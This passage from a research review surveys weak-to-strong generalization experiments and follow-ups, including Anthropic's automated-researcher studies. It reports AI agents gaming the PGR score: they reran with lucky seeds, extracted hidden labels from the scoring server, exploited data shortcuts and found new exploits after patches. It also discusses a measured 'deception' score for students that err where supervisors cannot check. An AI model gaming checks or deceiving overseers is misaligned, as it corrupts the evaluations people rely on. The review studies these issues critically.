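| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | Camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
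| Camelyon17, tissue slides | Hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

Average PGR on the three shifted datasets was 1.8%, compared with about 61% on ImageNet. The datasets differ in other ways, so the shift may not explain the whole drop. The altered ImageNet photographs are better evidence of the shift's effect, because their categories did not change.

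The effect was much less clear for text. When a supervisor trained on helpfulness labeled examples about harmlessness, the student's PGR was 21.8%, almost the same as the 23.3% it reached with a supervisor trained on harmlessness. The shifted version had three times as many training examples, which may have masked some of the shift's effect. On Amazon reviews, PGR was lower with a shift for both pairs of models that the researchers tested with and without one, although the shifted version again had more data. A failure this severe may therefore be specific to images, or to supervisors as limited as AlexNet.

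Jeon and colleagues' remedy, called RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first trains only on examples where all of them agree. As it continues to train, it learns how much weight to give each supervisor, and it usually ends up giving the most to the most accurate one without seeing any correct labels. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised average PGR on the shifted images to 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for a simple average of their labels. The researchers describe this as a 55% improvement, but the students still recovered less than a fifth of the gap. The supervisors in the main tests differed only in their random seeds, and the researchers doubt that this captures the diversity of human experts.

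Even data of a familiar kind can mislead a supervisor if some cases are rare. Most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. This link between background and animal is called a spurious correlation. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how such correlations affect a student when exceptions, such as cows in deserts, are more or less common in its data than in the supervisor's.

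Let a be the share of exceptions in the supervisor's labeled data, b their share in the data it labels for the student, and t their share in the test. In the simplest case of their theory, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the error due to the spurious correlation is proportional to

supervisor: (t − a)²

student: (b − a)²

The student therefore has none of this error when b equals a, however unbalanced the data are. But suppose exceptions make up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The supervisor's term is then 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. If the groups look different enough, the student does worse than its supervisor no matter how many labels it gets.

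The theory implies that balancing the student's data can backfire when the supervisor learned from unbalanced data. Liu and colleagues saw this on four image datasets, using supervisor-student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. Students beat their supervisors on average when both models' data had the original imbalance, but this gain shrank as the researchers added exceptions to the student's data alone. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, adding exceptions to the student's data increased the gain.

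Retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was about 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the wrong labels. It may help less with superhuman systems, because the cases people can label correctly will tend to differ from those where they need the system's help, in ways nobody has measured.

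### Students that do not cooperate

All these experiments assume that the student's errors are not deliberate. A more capable system might behave well where its supervisor can check its work and badly elsewhere. Burns and colleagues set this possibility aside in their plan for using weak-to-strong methods, which assumes that pretrained base models will be intelligent but lack long-term goals, and so will not deceive their trainers.

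*Super(ficial)-alignment* attempts to measure something like this behavior. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless replies, while a second training signal conflicted with this goal. In one version the signal rewarded harmful choices, and in another it came from examples of helpfulness. The researchers identified test questions that the student got right without the second signal but wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these new errors on questions that a strong model knew and the weak supervisor did not. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 0.75.

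On reward modeling, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened. Training through an intermediate model reduced them somewhat, but training only on correct, high-confidence weak labels did not lower them.

The scores measure only where errors occur, and the word "deception" suggests more than that. The researchers considered one innocent explanation, that a stronger model knows the answers to more questions its supervisor can't answer, so more errors will fall on those questions by chance. They found that the score grew faster than the number of such questions. But a supervisor's labels are also least confident on questions it can't answer, so a conflicting signal can outweigh them most easily there. Errors could therefore concentrate on those questions even if the student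 had no representation of what its supervisor knew.

The experimenters also introduced the conflict themselves. When they removed it and compared students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones, they found a similar pattern, but they called the result ambiguous because errors in the weak labels could have caused it. The experiment identifies a weakness, since competing goals can do the most damage where the supervisor is least able to notice, but it provides no evidence that the students intended to mislead anyone.

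### No answer key

An uncooperative student would be less dangerous if supervisors could measure how well the training had worked, but they can't use PGR for this because calculating it requires correct answers. EleutherAI, whose own results varied strongly from one dataset to another, concluded that people supervising superhuman models would need some equivalent of a validation set, meaning trusted examples on which to check a trained model. Even if a model generalizes as intended, supervisors need a signal more reliable than ordinary human labels to verify it. PGR can also mislead when correct answers are available, since AI agents told to maximize it have sometimes gamed it.

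One partial solution uses experts who cannot give the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, the expert rules out its answer a third of the time. If experts reject the model's answer on 10% of questions, its error rate is therefore about 30%.

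Yin and colleagues also combine these judgments with a small number of ordinary labels to improve an AI system. The simple calculation, however, works only if experts choose at random which wrong options to rule out. Real experts would probably rule out the most obviously wrong options, which a strong model seldom chooses, so the estimate would overstate the model's accuracy. The method also needs questions with a fixed set of options, so it does not directly apply to tasks such as checking a million lines of code.

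### A technique or a model of a problem

These objections matter more if weak-to-strong generalization is meant as a technique for aligning superhuman AI than if it is meant as a model of that problem. A technique has to work on the real system, whereas a model can be useful despite known inaccuracies, and researchers can improve it.

The original paper supports reading weak-to-strong generalization both as a way to test alignment techniques and as a technique itself. Its main text introduces the experiment as an analogy and says researchers could use it to compare different kinds of oversight. On this reading, debate and the confidence loss are techniques that the experiment can test. But an appendix lists "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" beside RLHF and scalable oversight as ways to align a future model. Leike and Radhakrishnan also discussed weak-to-strong generalization as an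 approach that developers could combine with scalable oversight.

Some researchers define scalable oversight broadly, as any way of getting good behavior from a model that people can only partly supervise. Under this definition, weak-to-strong generalization is a research area within scalable oversight, and the term also refers to the effect studied there. It becomes a technique only when someone specifies how people will provide labels or demonstrations and how the student will learn from them. This usage seems clearest because a developer can't apply "weak-to-strong generalization" without choosing a specific method that can succeed or fail, such as the confidence loss.

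If weak-to-strong generalization is read as a technique, it is unclear why developers who trust the strong model not to deceive them would take labels from a weaker model when the strong one could produce better labels itself. One answer is that the small model is only a stand-in for people, who should eventually fill its role. A trusted weaker AI might still generate some training data, but it should not be the only supervisor. Using the strong model's own labels would also assume that developers had already got it to apply its knowledge to the task, which is the purpose of the weak labels.

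Demski accepts that weak-to-strong generalization is real but regards it as an accident that happens because the student imitates its supervisor imperfectly. Demski compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos, who can't predict the typos and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. A much stronger student could eventually learn to predict the typos.

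This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that larger students copy fewer errors, but both could be true. Demski points out that imitating an old game console exactly takes a computer far more powerful than the console. Similarly, a student may need to be vastly stronger than its supervisor to reproduce all the supervisor's quirks. Imitation could then become less common over the range OpenAI tested and more common beyond it. However, OpenAI's plan assumes that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. It mentions a gap of perhaps four factors of ten in effective compute, fewer than the seven the experiments covered.

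Demski proposes instead to treat each weak label as limited evidence. Rather than making an answer certain, a label might double its odds, which would raise its probability from 67% to 80%. This alone only slows imitation, since ten doublings multiply the odds by more than a thousand. Demski therefore wants each further label to count for less, so that their total influence has a limit. If that limit were a fourfold change in the odds, and a student initially gave the supervisor's view a 10% chance, no number of labels could raise that probability above about 31%.

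The proposal is a sketch, and Demski says some of its formal details were rushed. Using it would require deciding how much total weight to give the supervisor's labels, which is hard without knowing how often they are right. Demski also does not expect it to make superhuman performance or generalization to unfamiliar data more likely. A co-author of the original paper told Demski that they had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

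Critics could see this line of work as capabilities research, since a better student is also a more capable one. Demski answers that it matters for alignment because nobody has a large set of accurate labels for human values. Progress on learning from poor labels would help with alignment, though it would not necessarily solve it.

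## Automated researchers competing on performance gap recovered

People can't use PGR to measure how well they are supervising a superhuman model, but in the laboratory a computer can use it to score every new training method. That makes it a convenient target for AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), described nine agents assigned to raise PGR. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship program, and its five authors included Kirchner and Leike, who were on the original OpenAI team.

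### Why the experiment suits automation

Wen and colleagues call a problem "outcome-gradable" when a computer can score a proposed solution without a person judging it. The weak-to-strong experiment qualifies because the experimenters have the correct answers but hide them, and can measure with one number how much a new method helped. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the problem for this reason and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Someone studying whether a model is honest, for example, has to decide whether a given test really measures honesty.

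The experiment is also quick to run with small models. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, open models with about half a billion and four billion parameters, and each finetuning run took less than two hours. They wanted a substantial gap between the two models and a supervisor that did better than guessing.

They built three tasks in which each question had two possible answers. In the chat task, the model chose the better of two replies. In the other two, it judged whether a mathematics solution or a piece of code was correct. Each task had an additional test set from a different or harder source, such as problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The agents developed their methods on the chat task. The researchers kept mathematics and coding for later tests because agents had found ways to solve those two without using the weak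 labels or the student's knowledge.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace, code for training models, and working versions of earlier methods. The agents shared their findings on a forum. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score. They had no prescribed workflow because fixed steps had made earlier versions of the agents do worse.

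Each agent got its own, deliberately vague research direction. One was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation," according to *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder (Clark, 2026). Without such directions, the nine agents soon converged on similar ideas, especially self-training. They still reached almost three times the PGR of the human researchers, but they progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score than they did with directions.

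### What the agents were compared with

Two of the study's authors served as the human researchers and spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers from the student without supervision, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

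The human figure is the score of the best existing method after tuning, so it doesn't show what people could have achieved by inventing new methods. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would also have put in only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result is good evidence that agents can search for methods cheaply and at scale, but weaker evidence that they are better researchers than people.

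The agents also had more freedom than OpenAI's experiment allowed. Burns and colleagues mainly asked what a student could learn from weak labels. Wen and colleagues accepted any way of improving the strong student's performance, "with or without leveraging generalization," and several of the agents' methods rely heavily on what the student had already learned.

### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

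EM posterior, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each weak label. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the correct labels, and updating the model used to estimate them.

1. *Ask the untrained student.* The strong base model compares the two replies under several differently worded prompts, with the replies in both orders. Each comparison gives a margin, which measures how strongly the model leans toward one reply.
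2. *Estimate the supervisor's error rates.* The method looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels. These rates differ between examples, depending on how confident the supervisor is, how large and consistent the student's margins are, and whether the two models agree. This step needs no correct labels.
3. *Combine the evidence.* Bayes' rule merges the student's leaning with the weak label to give a probability that each reply is better.
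4. *Train and repeat.* The student trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the error rates and the labels, and the method goes through this cycle twice.

Suppose the untrained student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the supervisor chooses B. On examples like this one, the method estimates that the supervisor chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The odds of A against B are then 0.7 × 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.6, so A still has about a 54% chance of being better. With a better supervisor that chooses B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, that chance drops to about 21%. OpenAI's confidence loss would give the student's prediction the same weight in both cases.

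The method works only if the untrained student's margins are clearly better than random, because it uses them to identify which weak labels are wrong.

### Choosing labels that fit the student's view of the data

Overlap density, with a PGR of 0.75, leaves the weak labels as they are and discards half of the examples.

1. *Map the examples.* The untrained student processes every training example, and the method stores its internal activations as a list of numbers. Examples that the student represents similarly end up close together.
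2. *Score each example.* The score combines four signals. It is higher if a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the weak label from the activations, if nearby examples have the same weak label, and if the example lies in a crowded region. It is also higher if the supervisor was fairly sure but not certain, ideally with a probability near 0.11 or 0.89.
3. *Keep the top half.* The method selects the highest-scoring examples, with equal numbers from each class, and finetunes the student on their weak labels.

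A wrong label surrounded by correct ones tends to score badly, so the filter should remove many scattered mistakes. Like the expansion theorem, the filter helps less when the supervisor mislabels a whole neighborhood of similar examples in the same way.

Wen and colleagues call this method "alien," though they found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive. But EleutherAI had already tried something similar, using a student's activations to filter out suspect labels, and got poor results. The agents' version did better, which could be due to the extra signals, the much larger cut or the different models. The study doesn't separate these possibilities.

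A third method reached a PGR of 0.93, the highest of those the researchers describe in detail. It searches the student's activations, without supervision, for a direction that separates right from wrong answers, and relies more on weak labels that agree with that direction. It then adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places. The final prediction is the average of predictions from 16 separately trained students. Averaging usually beats a single model, so some of this PGR may come from averaging rather than better supervision, unless the researchers averaged the ceiling model in the same way.

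### How well the 0.97 holds up

The agents could submit predictions without limit, so they could use the test questions to decide which methods to keep. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. This biases the winning score upward. If an agent submitted 100 equally good versions of a method, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would on average be about 0.125 too high. An error of that size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but the true figure could easily be nearer 0.85.

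The agents also gamed the score. Some retrained with many random seeds and built on the luckiest result. Others extracted information about the hidden labels from the scoring server, or exploited regularities in the data that let them bypass the supervisor. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified entries in which it detected gaming.

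The additional test sets did not reliably expose shortcuts, because some patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held in the harder problems. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. They did this with two methods from the chat task, changing only the settings for each new task.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The best human-tuned method got about half as much on coding. The mathematics result is the strongest evidence that the agents had found more than a quirk of the chat data. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

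The researchers also tried one method on a far larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about helpful replies. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tested on a production model. Wen and colleagues name EM posterior, while Anthropic's summary for general readers refers to the agents' most effective method. EM posterior scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best method's 0.97. If Wen and colleagues are right, as the greater detail in their account suggests, nobody has reported how the best method performs on a production model.

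Wen and colleagues' explanation also fits EM posterior. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, a problem similar to the runner-up's on coding. They suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, since they asked only for a one-token answer, A or B, and never let the model reason first. One trial of one method is too little to show that the results had "vanished in production," as The Decoder put it in the headline of its news article about the study, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, but it does leave the agents' success confined to a single pair of small models.

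Anthropic released the code, datasets and baselines, but no outside group appears to have published a replication.

### Who sets the target

Outside criticism has dealt less with the experiment than with what might follow it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people choose the metric and agents optimize it. At a later stage it describes, agents would themselves invent research paradigms like weak-to-strong generalization and metrics like PGR.

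They consider the later stage riskier because a metric's flaws spread to all the research that optimizes it. They also expect people to find flaws less easily in agents' work than in human work. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, and training them for human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers overlook. Metrics that people design can spread flaws too, as PGR's inflated scores on small gaps show.

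Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help developers train agents for tasks that have no clear score, such as judging whether a research project is well designed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people can't evaluate performance on the real task, they can't directly check whether training on an easier one has carried over. A high PGR on chat, mathematics and coding would not remove that difficulty, since all three have answer keys.

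Opinions also differ on how much people contributed to the April study. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that develop their successors, Anthropic cites the 23% and 97% figures as evidence that agents can run a research project from start to finish. The company concedes that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, but says their only meaningful role was setting the direction, and Clark agrees. This understates the human work, because Wen and colleagues also selected the models, built three datasets, removed patterns that agents might exploit, and tested whether the winning methods carried over to new tasks.

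Designing the test may be the hardest part to hand over to automated researchers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines how people direct research agents in creating benchmarks and finds that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations.

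### Ten alignment failures in place of one gap

In Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to give agents better targets than the weak-to-strong task. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small open model out of the behavior. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

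The new score keeps the form of PGR but changes both ends of the gap:

headroom closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

The experiment has no weak supervisor and no strong ceiling. It measures progress on a scale from the model's score before training to the benchmark's maximum. A method therefore gets no credit for what the model could already do, and it gets a negative score if it makes the model worse. The maximum doesn't depend on how well the researchers trained a reference model, but it may be out of reach, so 60% on this scale can't be compared with a PGR of 0.6.

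Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximized the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom closed on each. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the score is zero. This makes it harder to win by exploiting a single benchmark. In a separate check, methods that agents developed on only one benchmark did not generalize.

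The researchers also closed some of the loopholes from April. A monitoring model checked the code for every method before it ran and rejected any method that used test data or copied behavior from a stronger model. The researchers also hid one additional benchmark per failure from the agents to check generalization.

The share of the headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on a benchmark set about models exploiting flawed goals. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and most of them appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failures. This is much broader evidence of transfer than the April study had.

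The methods may have reduced general ability, though. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of the failures they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The safeguard missed this because it used only 200 questions, too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it. They also removed "reliably" from the title and limited the title's claim to well-characterized failures.

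### Agents against 28 researchers

This time the human comparison was with 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The scoring also favored agents that could keep adjusting their methods, because failing to improve even one benchmark reduces the total score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

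On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all the proposals. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, a far smaller lead than the two averages suggest.

Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. In April, assigning agents different, vague directions had helped a great deal, but giving them specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance had made them do worse. The August agents also began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have supplied much of what an experienced researcher could have told them.

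A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Most were attempts to get a luckier score by running the same model again, and none became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because the monitor in the August study was a Claude model, and *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents were not good enough at locating such hacks in its test, HackBench.

In the August experiment closest to the original question, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the two models were close in overall capability, scoring 156 and 158 on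 an index from the research group Epoch AI, and Sonnet 5 was designing training data rather than labeling questions it might get wrong. The 65% also comes from the same automated audit whose results Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to improve.

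## What later papers reused: the procedure, the metric or the findings

By August 2026, Anthropic's researchers had dropped the weak labels and the strong ceiling but still scored each method by how much of a gap it closed. Some other groups kept the three models but changed the metric, and others kept little more than the name.

### Eleven follow-ups compared

The table covers eleven follow-ups from 2024 to 2026, chosen to include at least one paper on each part of the experiment that researchers changed, including the loss, the supervisor, the task, the theory and the score. The selection favors papers with clearly documented setups and is not random, so the counts are only a rough guide to the wider literature. A paper counts as relying on an original number only if its conclusions would have changed if OpenAI had reported a different number, so quoting the 80% result in an introduction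 does not qualify.

| Paper | Models trained | PGR | OpenAI's code or datasets | Confidence loss | Relied on an original number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Supervisor, student, ceiling | Yes | Datasets and some code | Default method | Yes, the confidence-loss curves |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Supervisor, student, ceiling | No | ImageNet only | Baseline, then modified | No |
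| Charikar and colleagues, 2024 | Supervisor, student | No | No | No | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2024 | Supervisors, student | Not in main results | No | Baseline | No |
| Lang and colleagues on debate, 2025 | Supervisors, student, ceiling | Yes | Datasets | Baseline | No |
| Goel and colleagues, 2025 | Supervisor, student, ceiling | Used the student's gain instead | Datasets | Default method | No |
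| Lang and colleagues on selective labels, 2025 | Supervisor, student, ceiling | Yes | Code and datasets | Baseline | No |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, 2026 | Supervisor, student, ceiling | Modified | Own selection | No | No |
| Wen and colleagues, April 2026 | Supervisor, student, ceiling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues on CritICL, 2026 | No student training | No | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | No weak supervisor or ceiling | Modified | No | No | No |

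Seven of the eleven papers trained all three models, but only four of those seven reported PGR as OpenAI defined it, so the procedure has spread further than the metric. The eleven papers are also not fully independent, because some share authors. The same three people wrote both papers by Lang and colleagues, and Wen and Kirchner worked on both Anthropic studies.

Researchers who changed PGR tended to change its starting point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both replaced the supervisor's score with the untrained strong model's score, and Hase and colleagues had done much the same in their easy-to-hard experiments. All three scores stop a method from getting credit for what the strong model could already do. They also keep PGR's basic form, a fraction of the distance between two reference points.

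Six of the eleven papers used the confidence loss. Two adopted it as their default, with Goel and colleagues following EleutherAI's setup. The other four used it as a baseline for their own methods, which is roughly the role its inventors gave it. In the preview talk, Burns called the loss a proof of concept that was "not meant to be sort of the main contribution."

Only EleutherAI needed a specific result from the original paper, because it compared its own weak evidence for the loss with OpenAI's curves. Wen and colleagues reran the original method on their own models rather than comparing their agents with OpenAI's published scores.

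### Private models and private data

Outside researchers had little choice but to reuse the procedure with other models. OpenAI's supervisors and students came from an unreleased family of models spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The Pythia models, one of the widest public families, range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of text, so their compute spans a little under three orders of magnitude. Researchers can rerun the procedure with Pythia, but they can't test how well GPT-4 performs when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

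The reward-modeling result is even harder to check, because the human preferences behind it were also private. Later researchers used public preference data, on which the supervisor and the ceiling score differently than they did on OpenAI's data. If the student models in these later papers recover more or less of the performance gap than OpenAI's 10%, the data could be the reason.

OpenAI describes its code as a re-implementation that is "not well tested" and doesn't use the paper's exact settings. OpenAI promises "qualitatively similar results" when the size gap between the models is large and the user averages over several random seeds, and gives expected results for two datasets. The main program handles only yes/no classification, and a separate one runs the image experiment, so the chess and reward modeling experiments require additional code.

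The example command in those notes has GPT-2-medium supervise GPT-2-large and tests on 100 questions. At that size, the standard error for a model that is right 80% of the time is 4 percentage points, which could easily be larger than the gap between two such similar models. The example is therefore useful for learning the procedure but not for checking the paper. The guide *Getting started with AI alignment research* gives detailed steps for running the code because its author found this was not straightforward.

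Unlike OpenAI's other experiments, the image experiment used public models and data: AlexNet, DINO and ImageNet. When Jeon and colleagues repeated it, the student again beat its supervisor but recovered a clearly larger share of the performance gap than OpenAI had reported. The difference suggests that other laboratories might also get different figures if they could repeat the experiments on OpenAI's private models.

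### What the findings supplied

The original results still contributed to the template's success, because they showed there was an effect to study, which nobody could be sure of beforehand. If OpenAI's student models had merely copied their supervisors, other groups would have had much less reason to repeat the experiment.

Theorists were more interested in why a student can outperform its teacher at all than in how much it does. Wu and Sahai credit Burns and colleagues with introducing the paradigm, then use a simplified mathematical setting to ask when a student can succeed. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, also start from the finding that a student can outperform its teacher. Their teacher is a linear image-style network, their student is a two-layer nonlinear one, and their data mix useful signals of varying difficulty with noise.

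Oh and colleagues find two ways the student can outperform its weak teacher. When data are scarce, the student overfits the weak labels, which can be harmless or harmful depending on the number of examples. When data are abundant, it corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the improvement. The second pattern resembles the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in their students. The shape of that curve carried over from the original paper, and it doesn't depend on having GPT-4.

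Theorists also studied the finding that naive finetuning leaves much of the gap unrecovered. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their framework, training on weak labels does not bring the student to the correct answer even with unlimited data. The student's pretrained knowledge and the weak labels are biased in different ways, and combining them does not generally cancel the errors. Two other strategies also fail in this framework. Somerstep and colleagues propose a fourth with better theoretical properties, but concede that it is impractical to implement.

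Some later papers reused the effect as a way to make training data, without the concern about superhuman AI, and the analogy with human supervision hardly matters in this work. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) introduces the field as a promising paradigm "for scaling the capabilities" of language models. Its method draws better training samples from weak models by comparing two models' probabilities as the text is generated. The same model can serve as both the weak one and the strong one, which leaves no weak supervisor to stand in for a human.

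### Sandwiching

The closest precursor to OpenAI's design is an experiment called sandwiching. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, observed that GPT-3 seemed to know enough to give better health advice than strangers on the internet. It did not reliably give that advice, because it had learned to continue text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to practice on such cases, where a model already knows more than the people trying to direct it.

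The name comes from placing the model between two groups of people. On medical questions, for example, it might know more than laypeople and less than doctors. The laypeople try to get the model to perform as well as the doctors would. The doctors take no part in the training, and their judgments are used only to check whether the laypeople succeeded.

In OpenAI's experiment, the laypeople correspond to the weak supervisor, the model to the strong student, and the doctors to the ground truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and cite both Cotra and a 2022 proposal by the researcher Sam Bowman that resembled their experiment even more closely.

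Bowman found sandwiching slow because recruiting and instructing people usually takes several weeks. He suggested "artificial sandwiching", which replaces the non-experts with a deliberately limited language model so that an experiment takes hours. But he noted that if the two models differ only in ability, the weak one's best strategy is to get the answer from the strong one and accept it, which makes the experiment trivial.

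OpenAI's design avoids this problem by removing the conversation. The student is a base model that has not learned to follow requests, and it receives only labels from the supervisor. The experiment tests whether the student can work out the task from those labels. A reader of Bowman's proposal had published the main idea about a year before OpenAI's paper, suggesting that a small model with a clear goal could adjust a large one, perhaps by training a classifier, until the large model pursued that goal.

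### Self-training and noisy labels

Student models had also outperformed their teachers in earlier machine learning research. Burns and colleagues cite two examples, Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Xie and colleagues (2020), where the student was at least as capable as its teacher. Those students started from random weights and had access to correct labels as well as the teacher's, so their gains did not show what a pretrained model could do with poor labels alone.

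Part of the explanation also had a precedent. Furlanello and colleagues had noticed that one network has surprising difficulty fitting another's predictions, even when it is large enough to fit them. OpenAI's finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students do is closely related.

A third body of work studies how to learn from noisy labels, which are sometimes wrong. By 2023 its standard tools included losses that tolerate errors, statistical models of labelers' errors, and training that partly replaces the given labels with the model's own predictions. The confidence loss belongs to this tradition. Burns and colleagues describe it as closely related to Grandvalet and Bengio's 2004 technique of rewarding a model for confident predictions. But most research on noisy labels dealt with randomly scattered mistakes, which are easier to handle than a weak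 model's mistakes.

Even PGR resembled an earlier measure. Researchers had for years scored game-playing programs by how much of the gap between random play and a human player's score they closed.

Burns and colleagues added the combination of a pretrained student that saw no correct labels, a potentially very large gap between the two models, and another copy of the student as the reference point. Other researchers could apply the procedure to any two models and any task with known answers, without recruiting anyone. Burns and colleagues also treated the weak model as a substitute for people supervising something smarter than themselves, which gave the experiment a purpose that the older literature lacked. I would call this a real contribution to experimental design, though not a new learning method.

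### Would someone else have run it?

The ingredients for the experiment were available and others were already working on related problems, so it is unclear how much difference OpenAI made. Hase and colleagues released their easy-to-hard experiments in January 2024, less than a month after OpenAI's paper, so they had probably begun before it appeared.

Good ideas for alignment experiments can go unused for a long time. About 20 months after Cotra proposed sandwiching, a reviewer of the post could point to little work that had tried it, even though many people were by then finetuning models with human feedback. The weak-to-strong experiment also looked unpromising in theory, because the training rewards the student for copying its weaker supervisor's mistakes.

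In 2020 Paul Christiano, motivated by long-term alignment, led a project that trained models to summarize text from human feedback. In the post, Cotra thought it reasonably likely that a paper of similar scale and quality would have taken another year or so without him. That guess was about a different paper, but a delay of a year or two seems plausible for the weak-to-strong experiment too. Someone would probably have published a small version with open models by the end of 2025, perhaps under another name and with a different metric.

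Later papers made the least use of the full set of measurements, which others would have found the hardest part of the paper to produce because few organizations had a family of models that reached GPT-4's level. OpenAI's size may have mattered more for drawing attention to a simple procedure than for collecting data.

### Citations, titles and code

The 2023 paper earned an oral presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to Burns's website. This reflects reviewers' opinion of it a few months after its release, before most of the follow-ups existed.

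AMiner, a scholarly index, listed 267 citations of the preprint in June 2025, about 18 months after its release. Other indexes cover different publications, so their totals would differ. Citation counts also can't show which part of the work was useful, because a paper that reran the experiment counts the same as one that mentioned it in a single sentence.

Titles are a better sign that the name caught on. The May 2026 paper on pretraining by Yao and colleagues cites at least 16 works with "weak-to-strong" in their titles, on topics from image recognition to trustworthiness. But it cites works relevant to its own topic, and a paper can use the name without the experiment, as CritICL does.

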